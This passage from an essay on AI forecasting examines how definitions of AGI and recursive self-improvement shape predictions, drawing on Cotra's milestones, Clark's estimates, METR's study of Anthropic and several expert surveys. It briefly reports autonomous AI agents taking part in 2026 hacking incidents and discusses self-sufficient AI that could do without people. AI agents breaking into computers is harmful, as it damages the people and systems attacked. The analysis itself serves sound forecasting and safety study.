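The example assumed a spread of eight years, but a forecaster in 1995 had no way to know that. Suppose instead that AI outperforms people at most paid work in 2030 but doesn't learn as efficiently as people until 2060. The spread is then 30 years, which is 60% of the distance from 1995 to the midpoint, 2045. Irving's driver can look up the width of the Bay Area before setting off, but a forecaster has to predict the spread. Anyone who says the definitions' differences matter little because AGI is far away is also predicting that AI will meet those definitions fairly close together.

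Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes a 2024 interview in which Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that he and the interviewer would probably not agree "on the month or even the year" in which AGI arrived. He seemed to expect their dates to be close, and a disagreement of a year or so would not undermine a forecast for 2040. Toner's account of jagged progress suggests that people's dates would be further apart than that.

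Someone forecasting AGI far in advance also can't be sure which precise definitions of it people will eventually accept. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. I. J. Good wrote in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace of" an ultraintelligent machine. Computers later beat the best human players, but hardly anyone took this for AGI, so a forecaster who had defined AGI as grandmaster-level chess would have precisely defined an event that few people accepted as AGI.

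MIRI concluded that its definition of AGI should be provisional. It adopted Nils Nilsson's employment test and expected to pick a new definition within twenty years, "as AGI draws nearer". This is sensible for an organisation that wants to know roughly where AI is heading, but it would be a poor rule for a bet, since one party could change the definition before the bet was settled.

### How to answer honestly

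Someone who asks in 2026 for the probability of AGI by 2030 can still get an informative answer. If Ana gives 80% on the economic definition and 30% on Chollet's, she can report both numbers. When 2030 ends, a judge can score each one without deciding which definition is right.

If the listener wants a shorter answer, Ana can say "30% to 80%, depending on the definition". She should include "depending on the definition", because otherwise the listener may think she is unsure how fast AI will improve, when she might be quite confident of both numbers.

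Her two probabilities also limit what she can believe about the vague sentence itself. Pretend for simplicity that these are the only two sharpenings. On Fine's account, "AGI by 2030" is true if AI meets both definitions, false if it meets neither, and borderline if it meets just one. Let b be the probability that it meets both. Then b can't exceed 30%, the smaller of her two numbers, and it can't be below 80% + 30% − 100% = 10%. The probability of a borderline outcome is

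0.8 + 0.3 − 2b

which lies between 50% and 90%. Ana should therefore expect, as likely as not or more so, that 2030 will end with people still arguing over whether AGI has arrived.

Suppose she gives 97% on the economic definition and 95% on Chollet's for the year 2100. The same calculation puts the chance of a borderline outcome between 2% and 8%. A forecast made in 1985 for the year 2000, with 1% on each definition, would have left at most a 2% chance of one. The vague question works well for deadlines by which AI will almost certainly have met all the definitions or none of them, and badly for the years in between.

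Ana could also average her two numbers and report 55%. On Williamson's theory, "AGI" has a hidden sharp boundary. If Ana thinks the two definitions are equally likely to match it, 55% is her probability that AI will have crossed it by 2030. Philosophers who share his view assign small probabilities to each possible threshold of a vague word. But nobody can discover where the boundary is, so nobody could score the 55%. On Fine's account, there is no hidden boundary, so the number can't have this meaning. Either way, the average hides the gap between her two numbers, which the listener could have used, because a forecaster who gave 55% on both definitions would report the same figure.

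### Which event to forecast

Reporting a probability for every way of making the term precise would be tedious, so forecasters have to choose a few. Zach Stein-Perlman suggests that a good event to forecast should be useful to know about, or at least track something we care about, and should be easy to forecast. More tentatively, he suggests that it should be simple or concrete, and should depend only on what the AI is like, not on other facts about the world.

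These criteria conflict. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" tracks something people care about a great deal, but whether it has arrived depends on much besides the AI. Stein-Perlman gives an example in which the AI of 2025 would take ten years to transform the world if progress then stopped, while the AI of 2026 would take one year. The AI of 2026 brings about the change, but the AI of 2025 was already capable of it, and the definition doesn't make clear whether the 2025 AI counts as transformative. A score on a named benchmark is concrete and depends mostly on the AI, but it may not track anything that matters.

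Nilsson met the same difficulty with his employment test. At first he required AI programs to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. Later he asked only whether we *could* automate those jobs, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear for other reasons, as buggy-whip making did. With this change, the test no longer depends on unrelated shifts in the labour market, but its result is harder to observe. Employment statistics can show which jobs machines have taken over, but someone has to test the machines to learn which jobs they could take over.

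A forecasting question can still be ambiguous after the event is chosen. Stein-Perlman advises anyone who surveys forecasters to say whether respondents should assume that no catastrophe happens first, and whether the question is when AI *can* do something or when it does it. A survey should also specify whether respondents should give their independent impression or a view that takes other people's opinions into account. Otherwise, two respondents with the same definition of AGI and the same beliefs about AI could give different dates.

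He also doubts that a single threshold is the best thing to forecast. For some decisions, it may be more useful to know when AI will reach several lesser capabilities, in what order, and how far apart. Forecasting those capabilities doesn't require the word "AGI", and neither does forecasting a milestone from Toner's list, such as fully automated AI research.

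## The case for testing self-improvement instead, and the objection that it is no clearer

In 2026, many people who gave up forecasting "AGI" chose to forecast recursive self-improvement (RSI) instead. They had good reasons, but RSI also has definition problems, some of them the same as AGI's.

### Why self-improvement looks like a better question

If AI is speeding up the development of AI, it is doing so at the few known companies that build the most advanced models. These companies know how much computing power they use, how many people they employ and how well each new model does on tests, so an investigator can ask to see the records. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, did this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks going through internal test results,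 staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. AGI on the economic definition would be much harder to check for, because the evidence would be spread over every workplace where an AI might replace someone.

RSI is also closer to what many people fear. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relied only on a machine's ability to design better machines. Researchers at METR (2026) say they care about RSI because they want to forecast what AI will be able to do, and so need to know whether its already rapid progress will speed up. Learning that AI had doubled the speed of AI research would help them predict the following year's progress much more than learning that it had matched the median adult on most cognitive tasks.

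Finally, people can ask about RSI without settling what intelligence is. LeCun and Hassabis disagree about whether even humans have general intelligence, but they could look at the same records and agree on whether a company's models were improving faster than before.

The first of these advantages is smaller than it seems, because outsiders often can't see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research AI companies have automated, or on how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. A public forecasting question about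 RSI therefore needs a source that will still be publishing at the deadline.

### Milestones to use in place of AGI

Toner thinks people use "AGI" mainly to predict that the world will change in some fundamental way, or to say that AI still has a long way to go. For the second purpose, she suggests just saying "AI that's far more capable than what we have today". For the first, Toner wants people to name the milestone that they think will trigger the change, and to explain why. She offers four:

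- fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to an intelligence explosion
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could lead to massive and permanent job losses
- self-sufficient AI, which could keep itself supplied with power, chips and everything else, and so could do without people altogether
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it

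Only the first of Toner's milestones is a form of RSI. Toner attaches a consequence to each milestone, so two people who disagree can find out whether they disagree about the milestone or about what would follow from it. But the milestones aren't equally clear. "As adaptable as humans" has the same problems as Chollet's definition of AGI, and consciousness may be even harder to observe than AGI.

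Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, defined the third milestone more fully in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz and build chip factories, and it would have to keep inventing new technology as materials ran short. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

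Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do a few jobs and nobody knows how replaceable they are. This makes self-sufficient AI a vague milestone, but she values it because it exposes disagreements that the term "AGI" hides. Many people who say that AGI is already here would find her ten-year forecast crazy. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a joint interview with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says self-sufficient AI might never happen. Because they use the same definition, their disagreement is about the world, including humanoid robots, profit incentives and tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people have never written down.

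### What would happen without the humans

In April 2026 Cotra proposed three more milestones in Planned Obsolescence, based on what would happen to an industry if either the humans or the machines vanished. In farming, her first example, output would fall by 100% if the people vanished, because the tractors and harvesters would sit idle. If the machines vanished instead, she thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

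Apply this to AI research. Let R be the rate of progress with both humans and AIs at work, A the rate with AIs alone, and H the rate with humans alone. Cotra's milestones are:

- **Adequacy**, when AIs can make at least some progress on their own (A > 0).
- **Parity**, when losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the humans (A > H).
- **Supremacy**, when progress would be faster without the humans (A > R).

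Here is how an AI company might pass through them, with invented numbers that set R to 100 at every stage:

| Stage | Humans and AIs (R) | AIs alone (A) | Humans alone (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 5 | 60 |
| Parity | 100 | 40 | 35 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 104 | 10 |

At parity in this example, the company would still lose 60% of its progress without its staff, so parity is far from making people unnecessary. Computers have reached supremacy in chess. A human assisted by a computer can draw against another computer by copying every move the assistant suggests, but the human adds nothing.

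Cotra had previously defined "full automation" of AI research as the point at which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls that threshold "pretty arbitrary". Her new milestones are less arbitrary, because each marks a change that someone could care about for its own sake. Adequacy, for example, is the point after which an AI project without people could continue rather than eventually stop.

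She applies all three to both AI research and AI production, which covers chips, factories and power plants, making six milestones. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She expects the last step to be short because at parity there would effectively be millions of researchers working on AI instead of thousands. As of April 2026, she thought AI agents left to themselves would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, but she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy.

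People could be unsure whether even so dramatic a milestone had passed because, as Cotra explains, nobody would bother to hand research over to AIs that were only just capable of doing it. This is a serious problem for forecasting because if no company dismisses its researchers, even a clairvoyant who could see everything that happens in 2030 wouldn't see what would have happened without them.

The answer also depends on how long the humans are gone. AIs might spend three weeks carrying out plans that people left behind and then get stuck, in which case A would be positive over those three weeks and close to zero over a year. A forecaster could avoid both problems by asking about an actual trial in which a company gave AIs a fixed amount of computing power and no human help for six months. That question would be easy to score, though success in a small trial might not carry over to a whole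 company.

### Clark's forecast of research without humans

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts a simpler-sounding event. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, an essay from May of that year, gives a probability of at least 60% to "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* also reports a figure of 30% by 2027. If that means by the end of 2027, the two numbers imply a forecast for 2028 alone. Should the event not have happened by then, Clark's probability that it happens in the following year is about

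(0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.43

Clark doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he argues that AI research seldom needs them. Researchers usually take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come along only occasionally. So if AI can do the engineering, it could keep improving AI even without much creativity, only more slowly. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a famously original move. Clark concedes it is a weakly bad sign that people still cite that move as the standard example of machine insight ten years later.

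His forecast is harder to score than "no human involved" suggests. He explains the phrase as meaning an AI system "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", which describes an ability. A company might have such a system in 2028 and keep its researchers anyway, perhaps because it doesn't trust the system. Judges would then say that the event had happened if they looked for the ability, but not if they looked for research without humans.

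"Successor" is unclear too. Clark expects AIs to manage the whole process first with models well behind the frontier, because the best models cost so much and take so much human work. If an AI trained a small model in 2027 without any help, and that model was worse than the AI that trained it, it would be a new model but hardly a successor.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a probability of just under 30% to "full AI R&D automation" by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. That is less than half of Clark's figure. Clark and Redwood might disagree sharply about how fast AI will improve, or Redwood's phrase might describe a more demanding event than an AI that "could plausibly" build its successor. Ana and Ben's forecasts have the same problem, and averaging Clark's and Redwood's would be no more sensible than averaging theirs.

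### "RSI is the new AGI"

Some observers think people have simply replaced one fashionable, undefined term with another. *RSI Is the New AGI* covers the burst of interest in the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) after Anthropic published data on its own use of AI. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) had the same reaction to two pieces that OpenAI released about its research. He wrote of RSI, "I think it's their new AGI", and noticed that one piece never spelled out the acronym.

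*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a catalogue of quotations from 28 publications starting with Good in 1965, provides plenty of evidence for this complaint. Most of the terms in it appear once, and no later author adopts them. The definitions also refer to very different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI" is a system designed to understand and modify itself. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use "ASARA" for AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. The economist William Nordhaus defines a "Singularity" as economic growth of more than 20% a year. An AI could replace every researcher at a company without the economy growing anywhere near that fast.

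Even the acronym ASARA has more than one definition. In another paper from the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden define it as AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That amounts to 900 times as much thinking per researcher, which the first definition doesn't require.

The catalogue probably overstates the confusion. Nordhaus was writing about economic growth, which might result from RSI, and wasn't trying to define RSI. A list of everything people have expected AGI to cause would also be long. (The catalogue also dates Clark's essay to 2025, but the essay cites test results from April 2026.) But the objection can be made without all 28 publications, because Clark alone uses two definitions.

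Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, separates a "maximalist" version of RSI, in which an AI can design its own successor, from a "prosaic" version, in which AI companies become more productive and the gains compound. His 60% forecast is for the maximalist version, which on his account hasn't begun. He thinks the prosaic version has probably started at Anthropic, where staff merged eight times as much code in 2026 as in 2021–2024, though he says the evidence isn't conclusive. Whether RSI has begun therefore depends on which version is meant.

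The same month, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote, used "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and said "We are not there yet". Clark hadn't contradicted himself, but someone who read only one of the pieces could easily get the wrong idea about the other.

The ambiguity does the most harm when someone uses evidence for the weaker version to support the stronger one. Scribner's (2026) Axios article, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines RSI as AI building better versions of itself without human guidance. It then says researchers think they are approaching this threshold, but describes AI systems that run experiments "as directed by humans".

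Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, objects to conflating two kinds of recursion in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). In "weak recursion", a technology helps to produce more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron or railways carried the materials for new railways. AI has helped people build AI in this way for years. In "strong recursion", a technology would autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor, which has never happened as far as Ball knows. He thinks METR's study of Anthropic is good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion, partly because he suspects that people still specify most of the tasks.

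Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a bolder conclusion from the same study, writing that a "naive extrapolation" puts full RSI less than a year away. That could be right, but extrapolating from faster human-led research to research without humans requires explaining how AI will take over the work people still do. Calling both kinds of research RSI makes that explanation easy to skip.

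### What is the "self"?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. Salvaggio says that where we draw the boundary around a system affects what we think it can do.

One answer is that the self is a single AI model. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, a forum post, uses "hard RSI" for a model changing its own design while keeping its memories and goals. In "easy RSI", AIs replace human researchers and train a new model from scratch, as if GPT-5 trained GPT-6. GPT-5 itself would be no better afterwards. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, compares the new model to a child that then has a child of its own. We wouldn't normally say that parents improve themselves by having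 clever children, so if the self is a single model, easy RSI doesn't seem to be self-improvement.

Another answer is that the self includes everything that goes into making the next model. At an AI company this means managers who set budgets, researchers who choose the questions, and chips that other firms design and manufacture. By this definition RSI is not new, since companies have always used their own products and profits to make better products. If the self is only the AI, then RSI in the full sense had not been shown by October 2026, when Sarma and colleagues reported that no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors.

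Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, sets a stricter standard still in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, where he says a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. Cotra's six milestones address part of this dispute by separating research from production. An AI that designed better models on chips made by people would count for research but not for production, and nobody would have to decide whether it was "really" improving itself.

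Salvaggio also worries about who or what decides that a change is an improvement. Companies have recently made much of their progress by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. He argues that getting better at these doesn't show that AI is getting better at everything it would need to improve itself. He compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone placed next to its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it becomes a howl. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may not supply the variety of ideas that research needs.

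The comparison is most convincing where AI systems are the only judges of their own work, and less so where something outside the loop checks it. If an AI rewrites a program to run faster, anyone can time the program, and the AI's habits of thought don't affect the measurement. A choice of research direction is harder to check, because it may take years to find out whether it was good. Salvaggio's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that full RSI is near, but it gives little reason to doubt that AI could speed up the work of people who still make those choices.

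### Disagreeing about the scale or about the line

Defenders of testing for RSI can reply that RSI is less confused than AGI. People who argue about AGI often want to measure different things, such as paid work or the speed of learning. People who argue about partial RSI might agree on what to measure and disagree only about how much of it is enough, which would make RSI vague but not ambiguous. A commenter on the forum post about easy and hard RSI also treats the question as one of degree, calling RSI a continuum and asking how far out of the loop humans need to be.

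This would be an advantage. Suppose that AI has made a company's models improve 1.9 times as fast as before. Ana says that partial RSI begins at 1.5, and Ben says it begins at 3. They disagree about whether it has begun, but publishing the figure of 1.9 gives both of them the information they need. No single number could do this for people who disagree about what AGI is, because a system's score on economic work is a poor guide to how efficiently it learns.

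The figure of 1.9 is METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models improved on benchmarks after October 2025, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most, but not all, of the speed-up to AI. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. On Ana's threshold of 1.5, RSI has begun according to some of these analyses but not others, so the reply works only if the test also specifies how to analyse the benchmarks and which models to include.

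Zittrain raises the underlying problem when he asks how we know what counts as "better". Measuring improvement requires a list of tasks, and Majumdar showed how much depends on such a list in the case of AGI. But the list has to meet fewer requirements in a test for RSI. To say that progress has doubled, one only has to use the same tasks for both periods, without deciding whether they cover all of human cognition or what score a system must reach to count as general.

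People also measure partial RSI using different quantities. For Anthropic in 2026, they could cite eight times as much merged code, employees who on average reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, or benchmark scores that rose 1.9 times as fast. The first is an intermediate output of research, the second is uplift (how much more each person gets done with AI), and the third is acceleration (how much faster the models improve). Only the first two would meet a threshold of 5.

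People who disagree about partial RSI sometimes disagree about what to measure, but the quantities are connected, since researchers who get more done should produce better models sooner. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it may take an uplift of around ten times to double overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Her estimate is very uncertain, but it shows how someone could convert one scale into another. By contrast, it's hard to see how anyone would convert Chollet's measure of learning efficiency into a share of the world's jobs.

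Partial RSI requires the speed-up to compound, and one year's figure isn't enough to establish that. For example, AI might double one company's pace, which then stays at 2.0, while another company's pace is 1.2 in the first year, 1.44 in the second and 1.73 in the third. The first company's speed-up is still larger in the third year, but only the second company's compounds. Ana and Ben would need several years of figures before they disagreed only about where to draw a line.

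The natural scale for full RSI is the share of progress that would remain without people, or A/R in the notation above. Adequacy, Cotra's 25% rule and supremacy are points on this scale. Parity isn't a fixed point, because it also depends on how well people would do without AI. If A is 40% of R, the AIs have reached parity if humans alone would manage 35% of R, but not if they would manage 60%. People who disagree about full RSI in this sense mostly disagree about where to draw the line, but their main difficulty is that A is hard to measure.

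However, partial and full RSI lie on different scales. For example, if yields would fall by more than 90% without farm machinery, then machinery multiplies farmers' output more than tenfold, but it still produces nothing without farmers. AI could likewise multiply researchers' output by ten while A remained at zero. A steady rise in uplift might bring full RSI closer, but no amount of uplift guarantees it.

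Hard RSI doesn't fit on either scale. AIs could do all the research at a company and train better and better successors without any model redesigning itself and keeping its memories. The disagreement here is over two different events, as it is between the economic definition of AGI and Chollet's. A forecaster who says "RSI by 2030" has to specify whether she means the partial or the full version, but once she has, her forecast has fewer possible meanings than a forecast of "AGI" would.

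### What a forecast of self-improvement leaves out

AI could displace a lot of work without improving itself. Firms might spend a decade using the models of 2026 to automate customer service, translation and bookkeeping, even if no better model ever appeared. In her list, Toner links job losses to AI that is as adaptable as people, not to automated AI research. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, quoted by Cunningham, say that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise economic growth. Automating research would speed up the transformation but might not bring it about alone.

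Anyone forecasting job losses should therefore ask about jobs, and will need separate evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of GDPval, which OpenAI built with the help of hundreds of experts to test AI on realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on the benchmark, but AI's effects on the economy remained muted. If a test built from realistic work tasks is a poor guide to employment, the speed of AI research is unlikely to be a better one.

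RSI also leaves out harm from systems that can't build anything better than themselves. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 that involved autonomous AI agents, which didn't need to design a successor to break into a computer. A security official who waited for RSI before preparing would have been too late for these attacks. But whether the next generation of models will take two years or six months to arrive matters a great deal to someone deciding how quickly governments need to write rules for it.

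## How much forecasts change with the definition

The 50-point gap between Ana's and Ben's forecasts is made up. The best place to look for a real gap is a survey that the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. In it, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences predict when machines will outperform people at everything. The survey words the question in two very similar ways, and the answers are decades apart.

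### Every task or every occupation

In the 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. They told both groups to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

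Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

The gap appears in every wave:

| Survey taken in | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
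| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2016 date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put it 122 years away. AI Impacts published the latest wave in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and its dates appear in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The researchers answered in December 2024, so even the newest forecast in the table predates GPT-5.

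These answers are in the wrong order. If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, so FAOL can't arrive after HLMI. AI Impacts puts different versions of a question to different random groups, so perhaps no individual contradicted themselves, but the two groups can't both be right. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi asks whether the researchers really expect us to build AI that does everything better than we do and then "effectively sit on that for several generations".

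Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. That could explain a 69-year gap only if many respondents expected a catastrophe. Thinking about particular jobs may also have affected answers to the FAOL question. Respondents first had to say when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common kind of answer was a computing or mathematical job, much like their own. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all of them.

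Respondents may also have considered adoption despite being told not to. Even specialists can read the question that way. In their RAND report on AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey question explicitly excluded deployment.

The written definitions describe nearly the same event, so the gap between the forecasts probably comes from what people imagined when they read them. Writing down a definition may therefore not be enough to make respondents forecast the same thing.

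It is also unclear what to do with the two dates, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data and pools both questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling is reasonable if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, since it averages out the effect of the wording. But if half the respondents were really predicting adoption, pooling repeats the mistake of averaging Ana's forecast with Ben's, and 2073 isn't a forecast of either event. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in the choice to pool. He also finds that people have reported the HLMI result far more widely than the FAOL result, so someone who follows the news has probably seen 2047 but not 2116.

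Forecasts also change with the form of the question, even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year in which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They gave the other half fixed numbers of years and asked how likely the milestone was by then. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. Both groups had the same definition and the same evidence about AI, so the 17-year gap comes from the question format. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers.

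### Two checklists

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, tries to leave less to the imagination. Its question on "weakly general AI" asks when someone will announce a single system that can:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with it and try to tell it from a person, of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret
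- reach the top quarter of test-takers on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school-leavers' exam, working from pictures of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all its rooms in under 100 hours of play

The question on the "first general AI system" sets harder tests. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car by controlling a robot, average 90% on an exam covering dozens of subjects, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt. Both questions require a single system to pass every test, so a company can't qualify by combining four specialist programs.

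In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median forecast of August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on criteria like these had earlier fallen from about 50 years away to about five, even when the criteria included robotics. That drop is much larger than the four-year gap between the two questions, so the choice of checklist hardly matters to a reader who wants to know whether forecasters' expectations have moved.

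For other purposes, the definition matters a lot. Neither list mentions jobs, scientific discoveries or AI research. The date when the easier list is met may also depend on whether anyone runs its tests. The Loebner Prize has stopped running, and an AI company has little reason to spend money on *Montezuma's Revenge*. If no one runs the tests for years after a system could pass them, an accurate forecast will depend more on people's interest in running them than on AI's abilities.

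A checklist can also be too easy to satisfy. Metaculus has a question about AI that designs other AI, which its background text connects with RSI. Roughly, a system qualifies if it can build a programming system that can write a speech-recognition system from scratch. Some forecasters argue that AI already meets this condition, since a coding model can write a short standard script that trains an ordinary speech recogniser on public data. Although the condition is quite precise, it doesn't require the new system to be any better than the old one, so it can be met without self-improvement.

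### Letting a panel decide

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives results from April and May 2026 from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records at prediction). The survey defines AGI as AI that does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) was less demanding. It asked about over 90% of economically relevant tasks, and compared AI with the median person paid to do each one.

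The institute asks forecasters when most of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, rather than when some test will show that AI has met this definition. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the panelists will agree before 2100 and, assuming they do, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

"AGI by 2050" is therefore not an even bet for the typical expert. It is roughly

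0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or a 40% chance. (This is only approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the median of the products.) A headline that gave 2050 without the condition would make the experts sound more confident than they are.

The vote has an advantage over a checklist. If forecasters in 1958 had predicted when most AI experts would agree that a machine had reached the core of human intellect, grandmaster chess wouldn't have settled the question by itself. The experts would have noticed what the chess machine couldn't do and voted no. The forecast could still be scored by counting votes.

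But the forecaster now has to predict how the panel will vote as well as what AI will be able to do. If she is sure that AI will meet the definition in 2035 but that most panelists won't admit it until 2040, she should answer 2040. For dates late in the century, she would also have to guess who will be on the panel.

The institute had trouble with voting in an earlier question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, pointed out that the question asked what *percentage* of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, which isn't a probability. A forecaster might be certain that 45% will choose moderate progress, 40% rapid and 15% slow. She would enter 40% for rapid progress while thinking it had no chance of winning. Asking whether a majority will agree avoids this problem, because the answer is yes or no. The commenter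 also complained that the institute reported the answers as the chance of each scenario, rather than the chance that it would be the best match among the three. The institute agreed to correct that.

Putting the dates side by side shows how little they have in common:

| Forecasters | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
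| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes the "weakly general" tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes the "first general AI system" tests | October 2032 |
| Experts on the panel, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

The harder of Metaculus's two questions has the later date, but difficulty doesn't explain why the panel's date is eight years later than the researchers' date for HLMI. Because HLMI includes physical work and the panel's definition doesn't, HLMI looks harder, unless respondents took "human workers" to mean average ones. The researchers also answered before seeing the models of 2025 and 2026. At least some of the difference must come from who answered and how the survey asked.

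### A score out of a hundred

One can ask how close a system is to AGI rather than whether it is AGI. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in its range of mental abilities and its skill in each. The proposal's supporters disagree widely on other questions about AI. They include Yoshua Bengio, who warns about its dangers, and Gary Marcus, a sceptic of language models.

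Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed by studying which test results correlate. The list has ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. They adapt tests designed for people and award up to ten points for each ability. GPT-4 scores 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scores 57. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5 is near the human level on knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, and far below it on speed, memory, vision and hearing.

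Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to reward breadth, so that a system that only knows a lot of facts doesn't score highly. But nothing about intelligence makes hearing exactly as important as reasoning, and a system's score depends on the weights, just as it depends on the mix of tasks in Majumdar's argument.

The weights don't affect when AGI arrives, because a system reaches 100 only by getting full marks on every ability, and it then scores 100 on any weights. They do affect lower scores, so different weights would give a different rate of progress and a different forecast date. The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, which gives AGI in early 2029. This extrapolation also assumes that the missing points are as easy to get as the earlier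 ones, although Hendrycks and colleagues single out the storage of long-term memories as a critical weakness.

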